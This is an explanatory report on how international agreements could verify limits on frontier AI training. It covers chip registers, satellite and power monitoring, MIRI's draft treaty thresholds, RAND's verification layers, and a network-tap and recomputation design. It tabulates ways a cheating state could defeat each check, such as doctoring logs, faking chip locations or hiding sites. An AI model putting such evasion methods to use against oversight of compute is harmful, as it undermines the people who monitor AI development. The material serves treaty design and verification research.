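# Independent inspections of frontier AI compute and development, and what it signals when they end

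## What an inspection of AI development would check

Inspections are a proposed tool of international agreements on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day. A state or international body would send inspectors into another state's data centres and AI laboratories to check whether that state is keeping its promises. The idea comes from arms control, where inspectors have counted missiles and put seals on nuclear material for decades. Here, an inspection means access to a site, its records or its staff, in person or by computer, which a host state or company grants so that others can check a stated claim. Inspections are one part of verification, the whole process by which one party judges whether another is keeping an agreement, and which also uses satellites, informants and customs records.

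No international inspection regime for AI existed in December 2026. A month earlier, Shih, Song and colleagues were still exploring what the United States and China could verify together (*US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, 2026). The two governments had begun to discuss AI risks, and in September the United States had proposed an alert system for AI incidents to China (Stanciuc, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, 2026).

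### Why outsiders can check AI at all

Developing an AI model takes data, algorithms and computing power, or "compute". A laboratory can copy data and algorithms in moments and carry them out on a drive, but compute comes from physical equipment, specialised chips that are mostly in large data centres. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, gives five reasons to base verification on compute: frontier models need it, outsiders can detect it, suppliers can withhold it, engineers can measure it, and few companies control it. TSMC of Taiwan makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips, and only the Dutch firm ASML builds the lithography machines that print such chips.

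The size of a training run is usually measured in FLOP, single arithmetic operations on decimal numbers. The largest runs of 2024 took roughly 10²⁵ FLOP. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, estimates that the largest run it knows of, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶. It also finds that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020.

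The estimates in *Huawei Horinger*, Epoch AI's profile of a Chinese data centre, imply that one Nvidia H100 chip performs at most about 2 × 10¹⁵ low-precision operations a second. At that rate, a single chip would need almost 8,000 years for a training run the size of Grok 4's, and a hundred thousand chips would need about a month. Real runs take longer because they fall well short of the peak rate. A hundred thousand chips need a great deal of electricity and cooling. The largest site by power in Epoch AI's database, at New Carlisle in Indiana, draws 1,037 megawatts, about as much as San Diego. Analysts express mixed stocks of chips in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same computing power. The largest site by compute, Colossus 2 in Memphis, holds 1.1 million H100-equivalents.

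The chips in these buildings do several kinds of work. Training in the narrow sense creates a model by fitting it to data. Post-training, which includes fine-tuning, then shapes the model's behaviour and adds skills. Inference runs the finished model to answer users or carry out tasks. Most AI chips can do all of this, and developers move them between uses. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used about half of its compute in 2025 for research and training and about half for inference. In 2024, most of the research share went to experiments rather than final training runs. An inspector who sees a hall of busy chips therefore learns how much work the host can do there, but very little about which kind of work it is doing.

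### Four claims a host might have to prove

An agreement to limit AI development could require a host to make four claims: that all its chips are at their declared locations, that it has no undeclared sites, that the declared chips are used only for permitted work, and that a given model or research programme stays within agreed limits.

To confirm the location of declared chips, inspectors need an inventory and a way to count them. Each chip can carry a unique identifier, which inspectors compare with the host's list. They can also look for signs of tampering and leave cameras and seals behind. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to halt the race to more powerful AI, says in the *Summary* of its technical report on verification that inspectors could start on this almost immediately with existing technology. The weakness is that a host could move chips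 between visits. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes video inspections and random, short-notice requests for users to send back particular chips. Chips could also report their own position by timing signals to servers in known places, but a capable state could extract a chip's secret key and fake its position. For now a physical count is stronger evidence, though at a site as large as Colossus 2 inspectors would have to count samples.

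Inspectors would find it much harder to establish that there are no undeclared sites. Harack, Trager and colleagues point out in *Verification for International AI Governance* that a state can prove it has a capability by demonstrating it, but no single demonstration proves that a capability, a building or a team does not exist. An inspector can visit every site on the host's list and find everything in order, but the list may still be incomplete.

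An inspecting side can reduce the room for a hidden site by subtraction, as Harack and colleagues recommend. The supply of chips is finite, so every chip that inspectors account for reduces the number that could be running in secret. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) tried this with public data in *How to Catch a GPU*. Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that owned them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace much of the rest, which would leave on the order of a million chips without a known owner. Inspectors would also need to know where the chips are. By September 2026, Epoch AI's public map of sites, *AI data centers*, covered an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute. Intelligence agencies presumably know more. A secret chip factory would make this count unreliable, but nobody can build one for frontier chips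 unnoticed today.

The other approach is to search for the sites, and larger ones are easier to find. A facility of 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on such a small building. At 1,000, the cooling units resemble those on a hospital or supermarket, and at 100, the whole installation fits into a 12-metre container. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that searchers can find most facilities down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents if nobody is hiding them. That figure rests on one open-source analysis, in which a program that sorted satellite images recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four below. If the host hides its sites, they think searchers could not rule out facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. A secret site at the top of that range could repeat the Grok 4 training run within months. As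 better algorithms reduce the compute that a dangerous model requires, the smaller sites that searchers miss will matter more.

Inspectors can learn almost nothing from a building's exterior about whether declared chips do only permitted work. Any suitable chip can perform any computation, so a host that says it is only running finished models may be training a new one. Inspectors need evidence from inside the building: logs of what each chip did, records of power draw, and measurements of traffic between chips, which is unusually heavy in large training runs. They could also repeat a random sample of the recorded work on trusted machines, a method called recomputation. Harack and colleagues judged in 2025 that nobody could yet verify compliance with rules on data-centre computation, but that five years of serious effort would make it possible. They assume a cheat would split one large run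 into many small jobs, possibly at several sites, and they expect random tests of small jobs to expose a violation that large.

To verify limits on a model or a research programme, inspectors must examine more than hardware. If the limit concerns what a model can do, they need to test its abilities and confirm that the model under test is the one the host uses, because the host could submit a weaker one. MIRI suggests running the test in a protected area of a chip that can show the two models are identical, but adds that AI abilities are advancing faster than evaluators' means of testing them. The UN Scientific Advisory Board considers present techniques inadequate for determining a model's abilities from its internals. If the limit concerns research, the evidence is code, training records and interviews with staff. Harack and colleagues doubt that inspectors can rely much on interviews when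 the stakes are high, because the host can keep witnesses away or employ only people it trusts. Inspectors also face the problem of proving a negative again, since a convincing account of one team's work does not show that no other team exists.

### Three families of method

In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) compare ten methods, sort them by whose cooperation they require, and name a way to defeat each.

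| Family | Method | How a cheat might defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| National technical means | Satellite and infrared imaging | Build underground, or pump the heat into a large body of water |
| | Whistleblowers | Tighten secrecy and keep the organisation small |
| | Energy monitoring | Mask the consumption, or build inside a power plant |
| | Customs data | Make chips at home, or use older ones |
| | Financial intelligence | Buy through shell companies |
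| Methods that need access | Data-centre inspections | Conceal hardware and doctor the logs |
| | Chip-factory inspections | Conceal production capacity |
| | AI developer inspections | Hide code, or move the work to an organisation not registered as a developer |
| Methods built into hardware | Chip location tracking | Alter the chip, or fake its location |
| | Reporting by the chip | Alter its built-in software, or spread the training out |

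National technical means is the arms-control term for monitoring that a state does by itself, without entering the other state's territory. Wasil and colleagues extend the term to include informants and financial records. Epoch AI's study of Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, shows what outsiders can learn from public sources. Its analysts followed the site from the clearing of the land in October 2023. They inferred that a building was in operation from coloured motion traces left by its cooling-tower fans in satellite images, and they also noted water vapour and parked cars. They estimated the power supply from the cooling equipment, then estimated the compute from the power and the likely type of chip. Their estimates were 170 megawatts and 81,000 H100-equivalents by August 2026. They cannot tell from this evidence what Huawei computes there. Spies or hackers might find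 out, but a government that publishes what they learnt risks exposing how it learnt it. National technical means are most useful for finding undeclared sites and checking that a host's declarations are plausible.

Methods that need access can reveal more, provided that the host agrees. Wasil and colleagues take as a precedent New START, the nuclear treaty between the United States and Russia, which allowed each side 18 inspections a year, all tightly structured around counting specific hardware. They also cite the seals that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) puts on containers of nuclear material so that its inspectors can see whether anyone has opened them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as deployable now, limited mainly by the labour it takes. It also reports that proponents of the most demanding kind of audit, which would combine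 short-notice visits, destructive tests on sample chips and constant monitoring for deception, do not yet consider it feasible. Inspectors could therefore begin counting chips soon, but a check that a determined state could not evade is still some way off.

Features built into chips would automate part of the inspectors' work. Nvidia has sold graphics cards that detected when their owner was mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum, and Wasil and colleagues think that AI chips could report forbidden training in a similar way. But millions of chips without such a feature are already in use, and a state would have to trust that a rival's chips contain no hidden functions. Experts disagree widely about the prospects for verification between states, and the UN Scientific Advisory Board records estimates ranging from two years and tens of millions of dollars to impossible. Harack and colleagues are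 more hopeful about separate devices, for instance in a data centre's network equipment, which engineers might design and install within months because the chips themselves would not have to change.

### How inspections begin and end

A routine inspection follows an agreed schedule at declared sites. Some agreements also station inspectors permanently at a facility, as START I, a predecessor of New START, did at certain plants. In a challenge inspection, the inspecting side demands access at short notice because it suspects a violation. The Chemical Weapons Convention provides for such inspections. The treaty banning all nuclear tests, which has never entered into force, would let inspectors search an area of up to 1,000 square kilometres. Routine inspections are suited to checking claims about declared chips and what they do. Only a challenge inspection can take inspectors to a site the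 host did not declare, and somebody must first have a reason to suspect that site. That reason would usually come from satellites, informants or intelligence.

Inspections can end in three ways. The host may expel the inspectors, as North Korea did with the IAEA's at the end of 2002. The inspecting side may pull its own people out, as the United Nations did in Iraq in December 1998, just before American and British bombing began. Or both sides may let inspections lapse at the end of their agreed term, as happened in 2001 under the INF Treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which itself stayed in force. Calling all three "withdrawal" obscures who made the decision. The word can also mean a state's legal exit from a treaty, which can happen whether or not inspectors are in the country.

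## Counting chips: the draft agreement to prevent superintelligence

In November 2025, four researchers at MIRI published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a complete treaty text on AI inspections with a commentary on each article. They propose that the United States and China lead a coalition to stop anyone from building superintelligence, which they define as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. They believe nobody knows how to make such a system safe, and they would keep the ban until somebody does, possibly for decades. Companies could keep running their existing models. They accept that governments don't yet have the political will for this, and they call their numbers best guesses for negotiators to revise.

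### The thresholds

The agreement would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would not need approval. A separate limit of 10²³ FLOP would apply to post-training, mainly to prevent large improvements to the 50 to 100 models that developers had trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. Many of these models are free to download, so no government could recall them.

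The upper limit on training compute is about a five-hundredth of what was used to train Grok 4 and a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its V3 model. Scher and colleagues deliberately set it below the frontier because nobody knows how much training produces a dangerous model. They would prefer to limit what models can do, but no one can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it.

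Inspectors can count chips but cannot see a FLOP total from outside, so the agreement adds a second kind of limit. Any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, must be in a declared and monitored site. Chips count as a group if they are in the same place, have fast connections to one another, or work together on a job. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a companion text from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, notes that 16 is twice the number that the book of that name treats as clearly safe.

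A short calculation shows how the two kinds of limit fit together. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at 16-bit precision, and training runs often achieve around 40% of the peak rate. A year has about 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds, so the largest unregistered cluster could perform

16 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 3.15 × 10⁷ ≈ 2 × 10²³ FLOP a year.

At that rate, the cluster would pass 10²² FLOP in 18 days, 10²³ in six months and 10²⁴ in five years. The drafters assume 8-bit arithmetic, which doubles the peak rate, and 50% utilisation, so by their assumptions it would take about 7 days, 73 days and two years.

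Scher and colleagues accept that people could reach the lowest threshold on unregistered chips, but rely on the upper one being impractical to reach. The post-training limit is less secure. The owner of sixteen chips could break the agreement by exceeding this limit within months, with no inspector there to notice, if they started from a downloaded model that someone else had trained with far more compute.

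### The life of a chip

A new organisation, the Coalition Technical Body, would coordinate the inspections. It would keep the register of chips, approve transfers, test newly trained models and propose changes to the thresholds. It would pass everything it learnt to the United States and China, which would also run their own verification. If delay posed a security risk, the body's director could change a threshold immediately for thirty days. Both governments would have to agree to keep the change any longer.

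Inspectors would track AI chips from the factory onward. They would monitor the plants that make the processors and high-bandwidth memory, then the testing, packaging and assembly. A plant they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. The coalition could also cap yearly production so that no state could stockpile chips for a breakout, meaning a rush to develop a forbidden capability after leaving or breaking the agreement. The technical body would normally approve chip sales between members and refuse sales to anyone else. Governments would give 14 days' notice before moving chips, and inspectors could watch the transfer.

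Each state would have 120 days after the agreement takes effect to register its existing clusters. The register would list the location, type and number of the chips, their serial numbers where available, and the connections between them. States would update it at least every 90 days.

During the same period, states would gather the chips at declared sites. Large data centres could stay where they are, with monitoring added. Owners of clusters below about 1,000 H100-equivalents would move their chips into shared facilities but could keep ownership and use the chips remotely, as cloud customers do now. Inspectors would need to be able to reach a site within about 12 hours of landing at an international airport, and a state could not spread its chips over more sites than inspectors could cover. The timetable for small clusters is inconsistent, because the treaty text allows 120 days for all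 of them while an appendix allows two years for those between 16 and 100 H100-equivalents.

At each site, inspectors would compare the chips with the register and use tamper-proof cameras to detect removals between counts. Scher and colleagues call for devices that reveal tampering but do not set out a system of seals. They cite the IAEA as an example, which has more than 23,000 seals and 1,400 cameras in nuclear facilities worldwide.

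Inspectors would also continuously monitor the chips' use by measuring power, heat and network traffic on site, and could check the operator's declarations by rerunning computations. They could also make forbidden training harder by keeping the connections between chips slow. With the algorithms of 2025, training needs much faster connections than inference does, so a site with slow cables could answer users' questions but could hardly train a large model. At military and intelligence sites, the drafters would accept more automatic monitoring and fewer foreign visitors, though they concede that some members might find this unfair.

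If inspectors could not confirm that a site's work was permitted, its operator would have to switch the chips off, and inspectors would check that they stayed off. This could affect many sites at first. The drafters think that current chips are too easy to tamper with for remote monitoring, and that secure versions would take two to five years to develop. A broken chip would count as working until inspectors certified its destruction.

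A laboratory planning a training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would have to show the technical body all its code and training data in advance. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing, after checking that the code used only techniques on an approved list. The inspectors could not take data away. The technical body could halt the run if the model began to show worrying abilities.

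### Searching for undeclared chips

Scher and colleagues would search for chips a state has not declared by starting with the largest sites and working down. The table gives their estimates of how long a cluster would take to exceed the main training limit, and their ratings of two methods for inspectors from other states.

| Cluster size (H100-equivalents) | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Deadline for registration | Satellite images | Power monitoring |
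|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | Day 1 | Very useful | Very useful |
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | Day 1 | Very useful | Very useful |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 | Somewhat useful | Not useful |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 | Not useful | Not useful |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 | Not useful | Not useful |

The drafters rate supplier records and whistleblowers as very useful at every size in the table. Chip makers and server builders know whom they have sold to in recent years, and even a secret government project has probably bought from a company that kept records. Foreign inspectors would check samples of these records. The records would miss smuggled chips, which the drafters estimate at 100,000 to a million H100s in China alone.

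Whistleblowers could help because a hidden data centre still needs researchers, technicians and suppliers. The agreement would cancel any contract that forbade them to report violations, and members would offer them and their families asylum.

The largest sites need power lines that satellites can see, but a state could try to hide such a site inside an industry that already uses a lot of power. The drafters suggest that inspectors might visit every aluminium smelter to check for hidden chips.

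When such evidence pointed to a particular site, a member could request a challenge inspection. The host would have to open the site within 24 hours, and until then foreign officials could watch it and search vehicles as they left. Each country would receive at most 20 challenge inspections a year. But the United States and China would both have to approve each one, so either could veto a visit to a suspected site on its own territory.

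The ratings for satellite images seem optimistic compared with the findings of the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. For this study, an imagery analyst examined ordinary visible-light pictures of two data centres whose locations were already public. At Ajman in the United Arab Emirates, the pictures showed that the builder, Khazna, had exaggerated its progress. Khazna announced on 21 April 2025 that the steel structures were complete, but a picture from 3 April shows unfinished foundations, and the steel appears to have been nearing completion only in August.

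The second site was Colossus, xAI's data centre in Memphis. The analyst could identify its substations, cooling equipment and gas turbines. Photographs from an aeroplane had shown 35 turbines in April 2025, when xAI had permits for 15, and a satellite picture from October showed 12. Estimates based on the cooling equipment put the site's power use at between 200 and 500 megawatts, and the published figure was 300.

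None of these pictures could show how many chips were inside, what type they were or what they were computing. Parked cars showed only that staff were probably there. The Federation of American Scientists study also casts doubt on whether analysts could find even a very large data centre without knowing where to look, because it can look like other industrial buildings. The study covered sites of at least 50 to 100 megawatts, whereas 10,000 H100-equivalents need only about 10 megawatts.

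Intelligence agencies have better images and other sources, and a commercial satellite launched in March 2026 can map heat in enough detail to help find hidden sites. But a hidden site with 10,000 H100-equivalents could break the 10²⁴ limit in little more than a day. Searchers cannot be confident that a state is keeping to the limit unless they can rule out sites of that size.

### How the thresholds erode

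Even if inspectors found every chip, the thresholds would protect less each year, because developers keep learning to train equally capable models with less compute. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the compute required falls threefold each year. At that rate, in about four years a run of 10²² FLOP would produce a model as capable as one that takes 10²⁴ today. Sixteen unregistered chips could complete a run of that size within three weeks. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone reduced the compute required about sevenfold.

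Small clusters may benefit less from algorithmic improvements than the average suggests. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many improvements help little or not at all in small training runs and become useful only in large ones. If so, the danger from 16 chips would grow more slowly than the factor of three implies, though the danger from a hidden site with thousands of chips would not.

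In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) disclosed that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with less than 10²⁶ FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier. Grok 4, an older model, took about five times as much. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, BackslashN (2026) called this very bad news for agreements that rely on verifying compute. Another user replied that Anthropic's largest models may have used more, since the disclosure covers only most of its 2026 releases.

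A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP is still a hundred times over MIRI's limit, and 16 H100s would need about 500 years to complete it. But a rule with its threshold at 10²⁶ would not cover most of Anthropic's 2026 Claude models. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that the company had been recommending a threshold of 10²⁵ since June, and that regulators should also consider what models can do and how fast AI is speeding up research.

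Kaplan's figure also implies that hidden sites are more dangerous. On the drafters' assumptions, 10,000 H100s could perform 10²⁶ operations in about four months. A state with Anthropic's methods could therefore train a near-frontier model at a site that size, which Koopmanschap and Barten found searchers might well miss.

Progress has also sped up. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed OpenAI's figures on how well its models predict computer code they were not trained on. The models' error has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025. It is unclear how much of this comes from better algorithms rather than more compute, so the figures do not show that the yearly factor of three is out of date.

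Developers can also improve a model after its initial training. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, that were about equally good at predicting text after that stage. On a general capability scale, GPT-4o scored 127 and o3 scored 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. MIRI's agreement counts reinforcement learning as training and therefore covers it.

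The draft agreement's training limits do not cover gains from inference. Reasoning models work through a problem before answering, and letting them compute for longer often improves the results. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of AI progress and attributed it to reasoning models. An inspector who enforced only the training limits would have no reason to object if an operator let such a model compute ten times longer.

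Scher and colleagues put few limits on inference because the models of August 2025 did not seem able to contribute much to building superintelligence. That assumption looks out of date. In November 2026 Anthropic told investors that it might soon reach the point where AI had doubled the speed of AI progress. Based on an outside investigation of the company, Cotra (2026) concluded in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that it had probably already passed that point. If algorithms also improved twice as fast, the thresholds would weaken as much in two years as they otherwise would in four.

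The drafters wrote that once AI could automate much of its own development, an agreement would need more invasive controls, covering inference as well as training. Cotra's evidence suggests that governments signing the agreement now would already need those controls. Inspectors would have to find out what models were working on as they ran, and the drafters do not know how hard that would be.

### Restricting research

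The draft agreement would counter erosion mainly by having members restrict the research that causes it. The restrictions would cover work on better training methods for general-purpose AI, on ways to spread training over many small sites, and on better AI chips and ways to make them. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis or robots for specific tasks, could continue.

Scher and colleagues call restrictions on algorithm research "controversial and normally a bad idea", but see no alternative. AI improves through more compute and through better algorithms, and limiting one doesn't stop progress through the other. If algorithms kept improving at the historical rate, the size limit on unregistered clusters would have to shrink by a factor of three every year to provide the same protection. It would fall from 16 H100s to less than one in about two and a half years, and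 eventually inspectors would have to monitor home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that this is possible and think it would be wrong in any case.

Inspectors would monitor research by interviewing scientists, tracking where they work and placing auditors in former AI laboratories. The drafters think this is feasible because the field is small. They estimate that the leading companies employ about 5,000 technical staff and that a few hundred people are critical to frontier development. Inspectors would also look for unfamiliar methods in approved training runs, because these would be evidence of secret research.

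In the United States, the restrictions could conflict with freedom of speech. American law treats certain knowledge about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment it is produced, even by a private citizen, but the Supreme Court has never ruled on whether this is constitutional. In 1979 the government sued a publication that wanted to reveal how the hydrogen bomb works, which could have tested the question, but it dropped the case.

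A government could also misuse the power to track researchers and control all large computers. The drafters admit this, but they consider the present course more dangerous because it could leave superintelligence in the hands of one to ten people. Their argument for accepting the surveillance depends on superintelligence being close and on its builders being able to control it.

Enforcement may be the hardest part. Intelligence agencies would probably notice a large secret programme, but the drafters concede that a few researchers with ordinary computers could work unnoticed on a different approach to AI. Harack and colleagues' doubts about interviews apply here too. The plan also assumes that research depends on a small number of experts. As AI systems take over more of the research, inspectors will learn less by following people and will depend more on being able to tell what the chips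 are computing.

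## Checking what the chips compute without exposing secrets

Inspectors who can tell what a rival's chips are computing will also learn things the rival has good reason to hide. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that this problem is the main obstacle to arms control of any kind. Inspections must reveal enough to show that the host is complying, but not enough to help the inspecting side defeat the host. For example, inspectors who confirm that a military base holds no forbidden weapons may also learn how to attack it. If every inspection thorough enough to reassure one side would endanger the other, the two sides cannot make a deal.

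Coe and Vaynman model this with two states. One might arm in secret, and the other rewards it for not arming and withdraws the reward if it discovers cheating. Without inspections, a deal can hold only if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k.

Here k is the cost of an attempt to arm, λ is the chance that it succeeds, and G is how much better off the cheating state would be if it succeeded than if it were punished. S is the largest reward the other state can offer, τ is the chance that it detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded, and δ, which is below one, is the discount factor for the future. The left side is what a cheating state can expect to lose, and the right side is what it can expect to gain. Inspections raise τ, which makes cheating less attractive. But they can also improve the inspecting state's prospects in a war or an arms race. If those prospects improve too much, the inspecting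 state will do better to break the deal and exploit what it has learnt. Under some conditions, no degree of openness satisfies both states.

Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections because they would have exposed its military weaknesses, while France insisted on them because it feared German rearmament. The period's most successful agreement covered only large warships, which spies could track. Most Cold War agreements also covered weapons that each superpower could monitor by itself. Coe and Vaynman find that the same fear of exposure led Iraq to obstruct inspectors after the Gulf War.

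The severity of the problem depends partly on the technology. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) borrows a comparison between missile silos and fermenters from Vaynman and Volpe's *Dual Use Deception* (2023). Silos are large, fixed and easy to tell apart from civilian buildings. A fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and the factory around it may contain trade secrets unrelated to weapons. Daley places AI data centres between the two because they are easy to see, but one cluster may serve paying customers, researchers, intelligence analysts and the armed forces.

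To check that a training run stayed below a limit, inspectors might ask how many chips the host has, how it connects them, how busy they are and what they are running. The answers could reveal how fast the state can mobilise its computing power, which sites do national-security work and how a leading laboratory organises training. Exempting military computing from inspection would not solve this, because a host that wanted to cheat would put a forbidden training run there.

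### Six layers of verification

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, describes ways to oversee a rival's computing while protecting its models, data and code. It draws on a literature review and interviews with 18 experts to identify six "layers", each of which could in principle verify an agreement on its own.

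| Layer | What it could catch | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Undeclared work, through logs that the chips keep of their own activity | Some versions are common, but neither side may trust the supplier, and insecure chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | Differences between the data passing between chips and the declared work | Engineers could add them to existing chips, but still have to develop the taps and the analysis |
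| Analog sensors, such as power meters | Work missing from the host's declarations, when the declared total falls short of what the sensors suggest | Also possible with existing chips, but with unsolved technical problems |
| Whistleblower programmes | Any violation that an insider knows about | Nearly ready, but success depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews with staff | Contradictions between accounts | Nearly ready, but success depends on how well people lie |
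| National intelligence | Any violation, including hidden sites | In use, but adversarial and hard for third parties to check |

The layers that depend on people could start soonest because they need no new technology. The technical layers could provide more precise evidence, but Baker and colleagues expect that hosts could get around them until engineers have solved a long list of problems. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a report on a meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers, gives the example of "confidential computing", a feature that lets some current chips prove what software and which model they are running. The feature requires users to trust the manufacturer, gives little protection against a skilled attacker with physical access to the chip, and is impractical for the largest models.

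Inspectors could combine several layers of checks so that a cheater would have to defeat them all. If three independent layers each had a 50% chance of catching a violation, the cheater would escape one time in eight. Layers that depend on people are less independent, because keeping the secret within a small, loyal team would weaken them all. A sensible cheater would also exploit the weakest layer, which may be the search for hidden sites.

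Baker and colleagues designed the layers for work that occupies thousands of advanced chips for months. Checking smaller clusters would require more precise and more intrusive methods. MIRI's draft agreement would require registration of any cluster above 16 H100s, so it would need to rely much more on counting chips and searching for them.

### A design that releases only a verdict

Naci Cankaya, a researcher at MIRI, has combined network taps with recomputation in a design that engineers could add to existing data centres. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from 2026, assumes the hardest case, in which the host and the inspecting side are rival states with the world's best hackers, and each works with all its companies. The host wants to do forbidden work unnoticed, while the inspecting side wants to steal the host's code, data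 and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model).

Neither state would trust complex chips from the other. Nuclear researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that both parties to a treaty could trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple chips. Cankaya therefore proposes that each side use its own chips and check what the other side's chips send out. Both sides would need to trust only simple components that cannot compute. One is an optical splitter, which uses two fused glass fibres to copy a signal. Either side can examine it under a microscope.

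The system first records the traffic to and from a group of servers, perhaps a few hundred chips if they only run finished models. The host isolates these servers so that data can enter and leave only through monitored cables. A network tap on each cable copies everything that passes, including users' questions and the model's answers.

The tap then converts each batch of traffic into a hash, a short code calculated from the data. Any change to the data would produce a different hash, and nobody can recover the data from the hash. The inspecting side receives only the hashes. The host stores the traffic and a list of what each part contains. The host cannot later replace incriminating records with harmless ones, because the new records would not match the hashes.

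The host needs to be sure that a tap built by its rival sends out only hashes. A splitter gives the host a copy of the tap's output, and the host recalculates the hashes to check that they match. The host's own equipment also receives and resends the signal, which removes any message hidden in its timing or in the properties of the light. A second splitter lets the inspecting side confirm that the host has passed on the hashes unchanged.

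Later, the inspecting side picks hashes at random and asks for the records behind them. The host feeds those records into a small computing facility on its own site whose only outside connections are a few controlled links. The facility contains at least three clusters: one that the host trusts, one that the inspecting side trusts and one that a third party trusts. Each cluster checks the records against the hashes, repeats the recorded computation and compares the results. It then assesses whether the work was allowed, for instance whether the model was on an approved list.

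If the clusters produce the same verdict, both sides receive it. A verdict of no problem need only list the hashes in the sample. The records never leave the site, even in encrypted form. If the host cannot supply a matching record, it fails the check. If a recomputation gives a different result or the clusters' verdicts differ, the two sides investigate.

Recomputation requires identical results from identical inputs, which AI systems do not always give. Chips round off numbers, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the answer slightly. Cankaya proposes that the host record whatever affects the rounding, such as the type of chip, the software versions and the number of requests the chips process together. Cankaya has used this method to reproduce computations exactly for Qwen3 4B, a small language model, but the program does not yet run efficiently.

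The clusters also need fast chips, which are too complex for either side to trust fully. Each side could have a fast chip do the calculation and a simpler, trusted device compare the result with the host's claim. The fast chip would receive the inputs but not the claimed answer, so even a sabotaged chip could not copy that answer to fake a match.

### What a random sample can show

Inspectors could not afford to repeat all of a data centre's work, but a small sample can reveal a lot. If a fraction p of the records is false and inspectors check n of them at random, their chance of finding at least one false record is

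1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If 1% of the records are false, the chance that 300 random checks find only true ones is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so inspectors have about a 95% chance of catching the host. The table covers rarer violations.

| Share of records that are false | 300 checks | 3,000 checks | 10,000 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95.1% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| 0.1% | 25.9% | 95.0% | 99.995% |
| 0.01% | 3.0% | 25.9% | 63.2% |

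The size of the data centre does not affect these figures. Cankaya estimates that a fleet of 200,000 chips might answer 17 billion requests a day, and inspectors would learn as much from 300 checks on that fleet as from 300 on a far smaller one. Checks also add up over time, so if one record in a thousand is false, inspectors who make 300 checks a day have a 95% chance of finding a false record within ten days.

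But even a very small share of such a fleet's work can matter. One request in a million would be 17,000 requests a day, enough for a modest secret programme, and 300 checks would have a 0.03% chance of finding any of them. Cankaya leaves open how much secret work would be dangerous.

The formula assumes that the host cannot predict or influence the sample and that inspectors recognise every false record they check. It also covers only work that leaves a record. A secret training run might send nothing through the monitored cables until it was finished. To catch it earlier, inspectors could compare the recorded work with how much the chips should have been able to do over the same period. They could also fill the machines' memory with random data and check that it is all there, which would leave no room for a hidden model.

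Honest hosts will sometimes fail checks too. If technical faults spoiled one check in a thousand, the same formula gives a 26% chance of at least one false alarm in 300 checks. The inspecting side would soon wreck the agreement if it treated every failure as cheating, but if it excused them all, real cheats could blame technical faults. Cankaya wants engineers to measure the normal rate of faults before deployment and the two sides to agree in advance how to investigate failures.

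Cankaya aims to deter cheating rather than make it impossible. A state that wants to break the agreement while staying in it has to avoid detection every time, and it should be deterred if the chance of detection multiplied by what it would lose if caught exceeds the expected gain. Deterrence is weaker if the state expects a decisive advantage from a single successful violation, in which case even a 95% chance of detection might not be enough.

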